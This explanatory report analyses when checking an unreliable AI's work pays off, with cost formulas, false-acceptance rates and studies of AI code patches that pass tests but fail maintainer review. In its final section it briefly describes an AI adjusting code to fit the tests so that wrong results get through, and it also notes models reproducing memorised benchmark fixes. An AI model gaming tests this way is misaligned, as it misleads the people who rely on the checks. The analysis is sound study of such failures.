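# Checking AI's work in place of reliable AI: when it pays, where it fails, and what it means for AI milestones

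## What does it mean to check an AI's work instead of trusting it?

Large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code on request, make mistakes, and users often can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong. They can wait for systems reliable enough to trust, or use an unreliable one now and check its work. The argument for checking is that if wrong answers are easy to spot and trying again takes little time or money, a system that fails half the time can be as useful as one that seldom fails. Whether that holds depends a good deal on the task, particularly on how hard it is to tell a good result from a bad one.

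Factoring large numbers is about as favourable a case for checking as exists. Anyone can multiply two large primes to check that they give the right number, but nobody knows a fast way to find the primes from that number on an ordinary computer. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, depends on that difficulty. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public set of factoring challenges that dates from 1991. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), which Lu priced at roughly $414,000. He used a known algorithm, and AI coding agents helped him write and tune the software. The previous record, the 250-digit RSA-250, took 2,700 years of processor time on tens of thousands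 of machines, as *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reported.

Lu announced his result by posting a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". At first he gave no method, apart from a remark about paper and pencil that may have been a joke, but anyone could confirm the claim with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. The gap between doing and checking widens as the numbers grow. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. Multiplying the key's two factors back together by the school method takes less than six times as many steps as it does for RSA-260. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that a researcher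 at the AI company Anthropic had already factored a larger number with the help of the company's model, Claude, and some idle graphics chips. That result can be checked the same way, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

A legal opinion on an unsettled question is much harder to check. Suppose a company asks whether a new kind of contract would stand up in a country whose courts have never ruled on one, and an AI system writes a confident ten-page opinion. A junior lawyer can find out in minutes whether the cited cases exist, but has to read them to see whether they support the opinion. The lawyer also has to repeat the search to see whether the opinion left out a case that points the other way, and even a thorough search leaves some doubt. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes a similar problem in mathematics, where finding a solution proves that one exists, but someone who finds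 none must wonder whether they looked hard enough. There is also no known answer to check the conclusion against. Two good lawyers may weigh the same cases differently, and a judge may not settle the point for years.

By the end, the checker has done most of the work of writing the opinion. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers. Text can be plausible without being reliable, so a reviewer has to reconstruct the argument before judging it, and every later reader who wants to be sure has to do the same.

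Most work lies between these cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for a word on the tip of their tongue recognises the right one at once. Simian Words' *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful* uses this example to answer the complaint that an AI which needs checking is no use. News articles are harder to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how much effort it takes to fact-check AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about a tenth of a cent, and checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents, usually mostly for web searches. Checking therefore cost over 100 times as much as writing, but for a user deciding whether to use the AI at all, the better comparison is with the cost of a person doing the job. Twenty cents is very little next to an hour's wages, provided that the fact-checker gets it right.

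### Attempt, check, then accept, retry or hand over

People who work this way usually run a loop. The AI attempts a task, and the result is checked. If it passes, the user accepts it. If it fails, the AI tries again, perhaps with a note of what went wrong, and after some number of failures a person takes over.

A check is any step that settles whether the user accepts an output. A person, a program or another AI can carry it out. The check cost is the money and human time needed to judge one output, and the success rate is the share of attempts at a task that give an acceptable result. An automatic check needs no person while it runs. The most common kind is the software test, a small program that runs code on a known input and compares the answer with the expected one. For example, a test of a sorting program might supply the numbers 3, 1, 2 and look for 1, 2, 3. Programmers already run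 tests on AI-written code, and mathematicians pass AI-written proofs to Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that this practice will spread to other knowledge work, and that documents will come with a checklist of properties that several AI models have confirmed. This prediction is speculative and assumes that the models become good at confirming such properties.

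*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that people can often make a task easy to check by preparing for it. With an answer key, marking a competition mathematics problem takes a moment, and with thorough test cases nobody has to read through the code to see whether it works. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, and this saves the user effort overall only across many attempts or many similar tasks.

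Automatic and human checks often come one after the other. When an AI coding system finishes a change to a software project, it commonly submits a pull request, a proposal that the people in charge of the project review before they merge it. The tests run first because they take little effort to run, and a person reviews only the changes that pass.

Suppose a system retries each of 100 tasks until its answer passes a check, and assume for now that the check never errs. If every attempt has the same 50% chance of success, the system finishes 50 tasks in the first round, 75 by the second and about 97 by the fifth, averaging two attempts per task. A system with a 95% success rate averages 1.05. When an attempt costs a few cents, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

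But a 50% success rate can also mean that the system always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Retrying then doesn't help, and people have to do the 50 failed tasks themselves. The system still finishes the other 50, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of attempts, checks and people's time. Real systems fall between these extremes, so users can't tell from the success rate alone how much a second or third attempt will help.

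### What has to be true for this to work

Checking an AI's work can replace trusting it only if attempts and checks take little time and money, the checks are accurate, and someone or something catches the errors before they do harm.

An easy check is not enough when each attempt is expensive, as RSA-260 shows. Checking the factors by division cost almost nothing, but an attempt to find them cost about $414,000. If half of such attempts failed, each retry would cost about as much again, however easy the check. Attempts can also use up things other than money, such as a laboratory sample or a customer's patience.

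*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines verification as measurement after the fact, in which a human expert establishes within an acceptable delay whether an output is right. It counts a task as verifiable only if the check costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone would pay for that assurance. Automatic checks can exceed this budget too. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of workflows in which AI systems carry out several steps in turn, found that using another AI call to check an output could multiply the cost by up to 53 and the delay by up to 29. Those are the worst cases, and 53 times a fraction of a cent may still be cheap, but the costs add up in a workflow with dozens of steps that each have their own check.

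A check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes, and a false rejection is a correct output that fails. The sorting test above would falsely accept a program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever numbers it receives. If the test also required commas between the numbers, it would falsely reject a correct program that uses spaces.

Suppose the check on the 100 tasks passes one wrong output in ten. In the first round, the 50% system gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and 5 of the wrong ones pass, so 5 of the 55 accepted results are wrong, or about 9%. Retrying the rejected tasks doesn't lower that share, because each round adds right and wrong results in the same proportion. With the same check, only about 0.5% of the 95% system's accepted results are wrong. A perfect check would let the 50% system match the 95% system with about one extra attempt per task, but with this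 check its accepted work has about 17 times the error rate. An unreliable system can match a reliable one only if the check is good enough to make up the difference, and users can't tell whether it is without knowing its false acceptance rate.

A check can also be accurate but cover too little. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who has time to examine only a fixed number of a document's claims. If a bad document contains one false claim and the reviewer checks five claims at random, the reviewer will miss the false one half the time in a document with 10 claims and 95% of the time in one with 100. A reviewer who initially gave the document a 50% chance of being sound could raise that to 67% after finding no false claims in the short document, but only to 51% after finding none in the long one.

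It matters what kind of check an output has passed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a full recomputation, a quick local test and a superficial look for plausibility, and warns that they supply different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone offers 73 and 97 as the factors of 8,051. Both look plausible, and their last digits fit, since 3 times 7 ends in 1. But their product is 7,081, and the correct factors are 83 and 97. Multiplying the factors is so quick that there is no reason to stop at the last digit, but with the legal opinion it is very tempting to stop after confirming that the cited cases exist.

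The remaining condition is that the check has to come between the attempt and its consequences. A mistaken command in a test copy of a computer system wastes one attempt, but the same command on the live system may delete customers' records before anyone looks. Some work doesn't allow a check in time. Nobody can retry a payment that has gone to a fraudster. In other work, the evidence arrives too late. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which takes one line to propose and years to test on a general population.

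### Why forecasters care

Forecasters often track AI progress with a measure that already allows for failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task typically takes a human. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, did much of this work. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon that METR had measured. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it "could succeed around half the time" at software tasks of about five hours.

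If a user can easily tell which half of the attempts succeeded, a 50% horizon is a fair guide to the size of job the AI can take on. If not, the user needs the horizon at 90% or 99%, which can be far shorter. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast in April 2026 that by the end of the year AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected something more like hours or days on the same tasks. He attributes the long horizons mainly to the AI writing a set of tests and working against them for as long as the budget lasts, which lets it recover from most of its own mistakes.

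Partly on that evidence, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. But he thinks most research at AI companies is not easy to check, because it requires expensive experiments or judgement about which ideas deserve one. There is also reason to expect AI to look better at checkable work than at work in general, because developers can train a system most easily where they can score its attempts automatically. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Its main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because benchmarks become popular partly by being easy to score.

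Many milestones for advanced AI ignore checking. Some, which can be called autonomous-worker milestones, require AI to do whole jobs or projects without human help. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), from Elicit, a company that sells AI research tools, uses a milestone of this general type. It predicts that around 2030, leading laboratories will start to prefer firing all their human researchers to firing all their AIs. A checked-assistant milestone requires only that people and AI together reach a stated output or speed, however much checking the people do. If unreliable AI with cheap checks is worth nearly as much as reliable AI across a large part of the economy, then transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, could arrive years before AI meets any autonomous-worker milestone. A forecaster who watches only for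 autonomous workers would then notice it late.

If people must do most of the checking, and the checking takes nearly as long as the work, the economic effects won't come until AI is reliable. But an AI that runs its own tests and fixes its own errors needs no human help at that stage, no matter how often its first attempts fail. The two kinds of milestone may therefore fall close together for work that tests can judge completely, but they could be years apart for work like the legal opinion.

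## When does an AI that often fails still save money?

Whether an unreliable AI saves money on a task depends mainly on four quantities: the cost of having a person do the task (H), the cost of one attempt by the AI (a), the cost of one check (v), and the AI's success rate (p). The simplest calculation assumes that the check is always correct, that every attempt is equally likely to succeed regardless of earlier failures, and that the person always gets the task right.

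Suppose the user lets the AI try again until a result passes, and call the average cost of doing this C. The first attempt and its check cost a + v. If the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the user is back at the start and faces the same average cost again. So C = a + v + (1 − p)C, and solving for C gives

C = (a + v)/p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses nearly the same formula to compare language models with human experts. It divides the cost of one attempt by the probability of a correct answer, which amounts to setting v to zero. That is reasonable for benchmark questions with known answers, but it would badly understate the cost of a legal opinion.

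A more cautious user tries the AI once and gives the task to a person if the attempt fails, which costs a + v + (1 − p)H on average. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) considered a strategy in between, where an expert reviews the AI's output, asks for another if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task personally after a set number of failures. They concluded that this could save experts time and money, although they had cost estimates only for OpenAI's own models.

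Retrying until a result passes and trying once beat the person under the same condition. Retrying is cheaper when (a + v)/p is less than H, and trying once is cheaper when a + v is less than pH. Either way, p has to be above

(a + v)/H,

which is the break-even success rate. An attempt costs a + v and has a chance p of saving the user H, so it is worth making if pH is larger than a + v.

Suppose a person would do a task for $100, and an AI costs $3 per attempt and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs $10, an attempt costs $13 in total, and retrying until one succeeds costs $26 on average. The break-even success rate is 13%, so even an AI that failed 86% of the time would save a little money.

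If a check costs $60, retrying costs $126 per finished task and the break-even success rate is 63%. The AI now loses money, even though it is as good as before. It would lose money even if it were free, because the checks alone would cost $120 per finished task. The table gives the average cost per finished task at other success rates, for comparison with the person's $100.

| Success rate | $10 check, retry until a result passes | $10 check, try once, then a person | $60 check, retry until a result passes | $60 check, try once, then a person |
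|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $130 | $103 | $630 | $153 |
| 20% | $65 | $93 | $315 | $143 |
| 50% | $26 | $63 | $126 | $113 |
| 75% | $17 | $38 | $84 | $88 |
| 95% | $14 | $18 | $66 | $68 |

Retrying is the better of the two strategies only when the AI's success rate is above the break-even rate. Below it, each attempt costs more on average than it saves. The table also shows that a more reliable AI is worth more when checks are expensive. Going from a 50% to a 95% success rate saves someone who retries about $12 a task when a check costs $10, but about $60 when a check costs $60.

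### When the check makes mistakes

Software tests, AI reviewers and people all pass some wrong outputs, and an error that gets through can cost far more than a failed attempt. Let f be the share of wrong outputs that pass, r the share of correct outputs that fail, and L the loss from accepting a wrong output. An attempt can now pass because it is right and the check agrees, with probability p(1 − r), or because it is wrong and the check misses the error, with probability (1 − p)f. The accepted share of attempts is therefore

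q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

Each attempt costs a + v, plus an average loss of (1 − p)fL from errors that get through. The user needs 1/q attempts on average to get an accepted result, so the cost per accepted result is

[a + v + (1 − p)fL]/q.

Suppose the earlier $10 check misses one error in five (f = 0.2) and never rejects a correct result (r = 0), and each accepted error costs $500. Of every ten attempts, five are right and pass, one is wrong and passes, and four are wrong and fail. So q is 0.6, and one accepted result in six is wrong. The average loss per attempt is $50, and the cost per accepted result is ($13 + $50)/0.6, or $105. About $22 of this is for attempts and checks, and the other $83 is for errors.

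With a perfect check the same AI cost $26, so a check that misses one error in five eliminates the saving. It also raises the break-even success rate from 13% to about 52%. With this check, a system that succeeds 95% of the time would cost about $19 per accepted result, and only about 1% of its accepted results would be wrong.

For simplicity, the example assumes the person makes no mistakes. If the person also made a $500 mistake on one task in 50, using the person would cost an average of $110 per task, and the AI would be slightly cheaper.

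The accuracy the check needs depends on L. With a 50% success rate and a $500 loss, the AI costs less than the $100 person only if the check misses fewer than about 18% of errors. With a $5,000 loss, it must miss fewer than about 1.5%. False rejections do less damage because they only waste attempts. With a check that caught every error but rejected one correct result in five, the cost would be $32.50. So when errors are expensive, a strict check is usually worth having even if it rejects some correct work.

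Another option is to check twice. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate that each additional independent check multiplies the odds of error among accepted results by f/(1 − r). In the example, the odds are 1 to 5 after one check and 1 to 25 after two, so the share of accepted results that are wrong falls from about 17% to about 4%. Even with two checks to pay for on every attempt, the cost per accepted result falls from $105 to about $63. A third check catches a few more errors but raises the cost to about $69.

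These savings disappear if the checks miss the same errors. If a second check passed everything the first one passed, it would catch no additional errors, and the cost would rise to about $122. Asking the same AI model to review an output twice may be closer to this than to running two independent checks.

If the AI is reliable enough, the user may save money by not checking its work at all. With no check, v is zero and every error gets through, so the cost is a + (1 − p)L. At a 95% success rate and a $500 loss per error, this comes to $28, compared with $66 with a perfect $60 check and $14 with a perfect $10 check. A cheap, accurate check is therefore still worth having. At a 50% success rate, going without a check would cost $253. These calculations require an estimate of L, which is hard to make when the harm falls on someone else or appears years later.

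### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formula for retrying also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. For the AI described earlier that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, the formula still gives $26 per task with a perfect $10 check, but half the tasks actually cost $13 each and the user never finishes the others.

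A user who tries the AI once and turns to a person if it fails still pays $63 on average. A second try before turning to a person raises the average to $69.50, because the second try never works. If the tries were independent, the second would lower the average to $44.50.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) works through a less extreme case. Half the tasks have a 90% chance of success on each attempt and half have a 10% chance, so the first attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Most of the easy tasks succeed at once, so 90% of the tasks that fail are hard. A second attempt at the failed tasks succeeds only 18% of the time, so two attempts finish 59% of all tasks, instead of the 75% expected if attempts were independent. Average spending on attempts is the same as it would be with independent attempts, so each finished task costs 27% more.

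More generally, Huang shows that allowing a second attempt raises the cost per finished task by a fraction equal to the variance of the tasks' success rates divided by the share of tasks finished within two attempts. Here that is 0.16/0.59, which gives the 27%. If every task had the same success rate, the variance would be zero and retrying wouldn't change the cost per finished task.

Repeated attempts at real tasks are much closer to Huang's example than to independent attempts. Huang used records of four separate runs by OpenHands, a coding agent running here on OpenAI's GPT-5, on each of 500 software tasks. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks and four completed 70.0%, whereas four independent attempts would have completed about 97%. Four attempts raised the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The increase was typically about 77% across 12 other combinations of coding agent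 and settings, and about 24% in a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

Better models have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, long chains of arithmetic steps. It got about 5% of the steps wrong on average, but the error rate varied so much from one point in a chain to another that the data did not fit a model of independent errors at a single rate.

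### When to stop trying

After the AI has failed several times, the user can pay a person H to do the task, or pay a + v for one more attempt and turn to the person only if that fails too. If p′ is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the user who tries again still pays H with probability 1 − p′. Another attempt therefore saves money on average only if p′ is above (a + v)/H, regardless of how much the user has already spent. This is the same break-even success rate as before, but the user has to compare it with the AI's success rate on tasks still unsolved after the earlier attempts, not with its overall success rate.

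In Huang's example, where a check costs $10 and having a person do the task costs $100, the break-even success rate is 13%. The second attempt has an 18% chance of success, so it is worth making. A third would have only about an 11% chance, so the user should stop after two. The average cost per task, including tasks that end up going to a person, is $63 with one attempt, $60.50 with two and about $61.30 with three. The second attempt therefore saves only $2.50, much less than a user would expect from the overall success rate of 50% alone.

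A user with records of past attempts can estimate p′ for each retry by calculating what share of the tasks that had failed every earlier attempt passed on that one. In the OpenHands records, about 16% of the tasks that failed the first attempt passed the second. About 7% of the remaining tasks passed the third, and about 5% of those still left passed the fourth. Fourth attempts cost roughly $0.48 each, so each extra task they completed cost $10.14.

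Whether the fourth attempt is worth making depends almost entirely on who does the checking. Suppose a person charges $100 to do each task. If automatic tests check the AI's result at almost no cost, the break-even success rate is about 0.5%, so a fourth attempt with a 5% chance of success is easily worth making. If a person checks each attempt for $10, the break-even rate is about 10.5%, and the user should stop after the second attempt.

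This rule looks only one attempt ahead, which is enough if the chance of success never rises after a failure. Huang shows that this condition holds when each attempt starts afresh and each task's own success rate stays fixed. But if the AI can use an error message from a failed attempt, the second attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. It can then be worth paying for an unpromising attempt because of what the AI learns from it.

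False acceptances are another reason to stop retrying early. With the AI that can never do half the tasks and the check that misses one error in five, a user who retries until something passes will eventually accept a wrong answer on every impossible task. Half of the accepted results will be wrong, and with a $500 loss per error, the average cost will be $289, compared with $103 for trying once and then turning to a person. The earlier calculation, in which one accepted result in six was wrong, holds for retries only if the attempts are independent.

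METR (2026) set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents could run many experiments, and training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that keeps trying will sometimes see an improvement that isn't there. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gain when it retested the final versions they produced. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

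The same experiment shows that repeated runs have diminishing returns even when the result is a score rather than a pass or fail. METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and that a person would need a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, to do as well as the agent. But if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, running it again is like retrying a task it can't do.

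For work of this kind, a note METR published in July 2026 suggests scoring an AI by the value of its result minus what it spent. An agent may do better the more it spends, so the score uses the spending level that makes this difference largest. If nobody can price the result, METR suggests using what a person would have charged to do equally well. In the worked example, one attempt has a 50% chance of success, so on average it does $50 worth of the person's work. The attempt and its check cost $13, so the saving is $37. This is the difference between the person's $100 charge and the $63 average cost of trying the AI once.

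METR also points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. The cost model gives the opposite result if the user keeps paying for a perfect $10 check. For someone who retries after failures, going from 40% to 45% then saves about $3.60 per task, and going from 95% to 100% saves about $0.70. But a user who knew that the AI never failed could drop the check and pay only $3 for the attempt. Compared with checking a 95% reliable AI, that would save about $11 per task with the $10 check and about $63 with the $60 one. So most of the value of the last few percentage points comes from no longer having to check, which requires knowing that the AI is that reliable.

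### How much does an attempt cost?

The $3 attempt in the worked example is in line with a Redwood Research estimate that an AI attempt costs roughly 3% of the human cost for tasks at the AI's 50% time horizon. Other estimates are much higher. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of how the length of task each model could do grew with the money spent on it. He divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task, and compared the result with a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

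At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, or under 1% to about 33% of the human rate. But those rates were for tasks shorter than the longest ones the models could do. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 an hour to $13 on tasks near the limit of its abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, on the longest tasks it could do half the time. If an attempt costs more than hiring a person for the task, using the AI loses money even if it always succeeds and checking is free.

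Ord warns against relying too heavily on the OpenAI figures, because METR's prices for those models seemed to be estimates and could be several times too high. He calls the evidence that hourly costs are rising "moderate", and it comes from a small set of models that newer ones have since overtaken. Prices for a given ability can also fall quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to a hard quantitative problem halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Ord's figures are therefore better evidence about the hardest tasks a new model can just about do than about tasks it does easily.

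*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people charged an average of $24.79 for an ordinary task, while OpenHands agents cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another, or about 4% and 10% of the human cost. These figures count attempts whether or not the work was good enough to use, so in the cost model they give values for a but not for p or v.

Longer tasks cost more to attempt, and the cost depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks, and the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90. The most expensive model, Opus 4.7, scored highest, at 0.790, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A user who can check results cheaply would do better with GPT-5.5 unless the small difference in score is worth a lot.

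Estimates based only on the AI company's charges can also leave out much of the cost. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the agents had continuous use of powerful computers to test their ideas, and these tests made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The full cost of those runs was therefore about three to ten times the cost without the tests. METR thinks a better setup would have used far fewer tests, but its July note still recommends counting every cost, including tests.

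The exact value of a matters less when checks are cheap and tasks are expensive. If an attempt in the worked example cost $30 instead of $3, the break-even success rate with the $10 check would rise from 13% to 40%. The system that succeeds 50% of the time would then cost $80 per task, which is still slightly cheaper than the person.

When another AI does the checking, v is usually of the same order as a. Zhao and colleagues found that asking GPT-6 Astra whether an answer was right cost 87% as much as asking it to solve the problem. Checking every step of a longer job costs more. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, checking every step made a run 2.1 to 3.9 times as expensive as a run without checks. Checks can save money by making the run shorter, but the largest reductions in the study were 17% for one model and 19% for another, too little to pay for checking every step.

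Even so, these costs are small next to the cost of a person's time. If an attempt costs $3 and an AI check costs 87% as much, the total is about $5.60, and the break-even success rate on a $100 task is about 6%. If a person paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking instead, v is $20 and the break-even rate is 23%. If the person spends half an hour, the break-even rate is 63%.

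## How far can tests, proofs and AI reviewers be trusted to catch errors?

In the worked example, a check that missed one error in five was enough to wipe out the saving from an unreliable AI. Automatic checks cost so little that users will want to rely on them, but their miss rate is much harder to find out than their cost. Software tests, proof checkers and AI reviewers also miss different kinds of error, so a good record for one does not show that the others are reliable.

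### What does passing the tests show?

Code that passes its tests gives the right answers on the inputs tested. It may still fail on other inputs, or be so badly written that nobody wants to maintain it.

Much of the evidence on this gap comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source projects with the human-written pull requests that resolved them. The AI receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch, or set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch must then pass two sets of tests, neither of which the AI sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes if the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so it catches changes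 that break something else. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that reviewers screened to try to remove unfair tests and vague descriptions.

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether patches that pass these tests are good enough to use. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they would in their own project.

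The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score across the models.

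Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. If an acceptable patch is one that a maintainer would merge, 79% of the attempts were unacceptable, and 44% of those passed the tests. With the adjustment, this false acceptance rate is about 35%. Both rates are well above the 20% in the worked example.

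The loss from a false acceptance depends on what is wrong with the patch. Some rejected patches contained bugs or did not resolve the issue, although they had passed every test. Others broke unrelated code. Many had only quality problems, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions, and a maintainer can send such patches back with a comment. The mix varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

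Patches that failed the tests were nearly always invalid. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The tests are therefore useful as a first filter, even though they are a poor final check. They reduce the number of AI patches a maintainer would have to review to find one worth merging from nearly five to fewer than three.

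METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The reviews also weren't fully realistic. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, they may have recognised some human patches, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The sample was narrow, with three projects from one benchmark, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

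The study is therefore better evidence that test scores overstate what an AI can finish alone than of the size of the overstatement today. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although METR had to extrapolate because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

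An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used harder tasks and found the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches in detail and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task required.

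A patch that nobody would merge can still save work, though. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Its figures imply about 48 minutes for patches that had failed. The cost model gives a failed attempt no value, so it understates the AI's value when a person can start from what it wrote. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

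### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently across 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description did not mention. In one problem from pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one change to the sympy mathematics library had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the AI received the description of only one.

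The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. This seems to conflict with METR's result, since METR found only one valid patch among the rejected ones. But OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common, and many patches deserve to fail even when a problem's tests are unfair. METR's sample was also small and not random.

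Retrying doesn't help when a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, because the AI can pass only by a lucky guess. In an ordinary project, someone who sees the test fail ten times can read it and fix it. Nobody does this on a benchmark, so the AI's score is lower than it should be.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software might have added it. The fixes are public, and models can absorb them during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the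 research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or vague instructions, as before. Others have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault that the engineers reviewing them named most often.

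### Why retrying makes weak tests worse

The more often an AI attempts a task, the more wrong results get through any gap in a fixed set of tests. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks, on which each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and 50 hard ones, on which it has a 1% chance. On every task, each attempt also has a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that the tests miss. After one attempt at each task, the tests have passed about 27 results, of which two, or about 7%, are wrong.

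If the AI can instead make up to 100 attempts at each task, stopping when one passes, the tests pass about 98 results, of which about 34 are wrong. Retrying alone raises the share of accepted results that are wrong from 7% to 34%. The AI gets nearly all of the easy tasks right within a few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks, where a result that passes is twice as likely to be wrong as right. The earlier example, in which half the tasks were impossible, was an extreme case of the same effect.

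An AI that reads the failure messages may get a wrong result past the tests even sooner, since it can adjust its code to whatever the tests measure. A second set of tests that the AI never sees is a good defence. If it caught nine out of ten of the wrong results that had passed the first set, about 3 of the 67 accepted results would be wrong, or 5%, and a person would have to do the remaining 33 tasks. But this works only once per task, because if the AI may try again each time it fails the second set, the two sets together amount to one longer fixed test.

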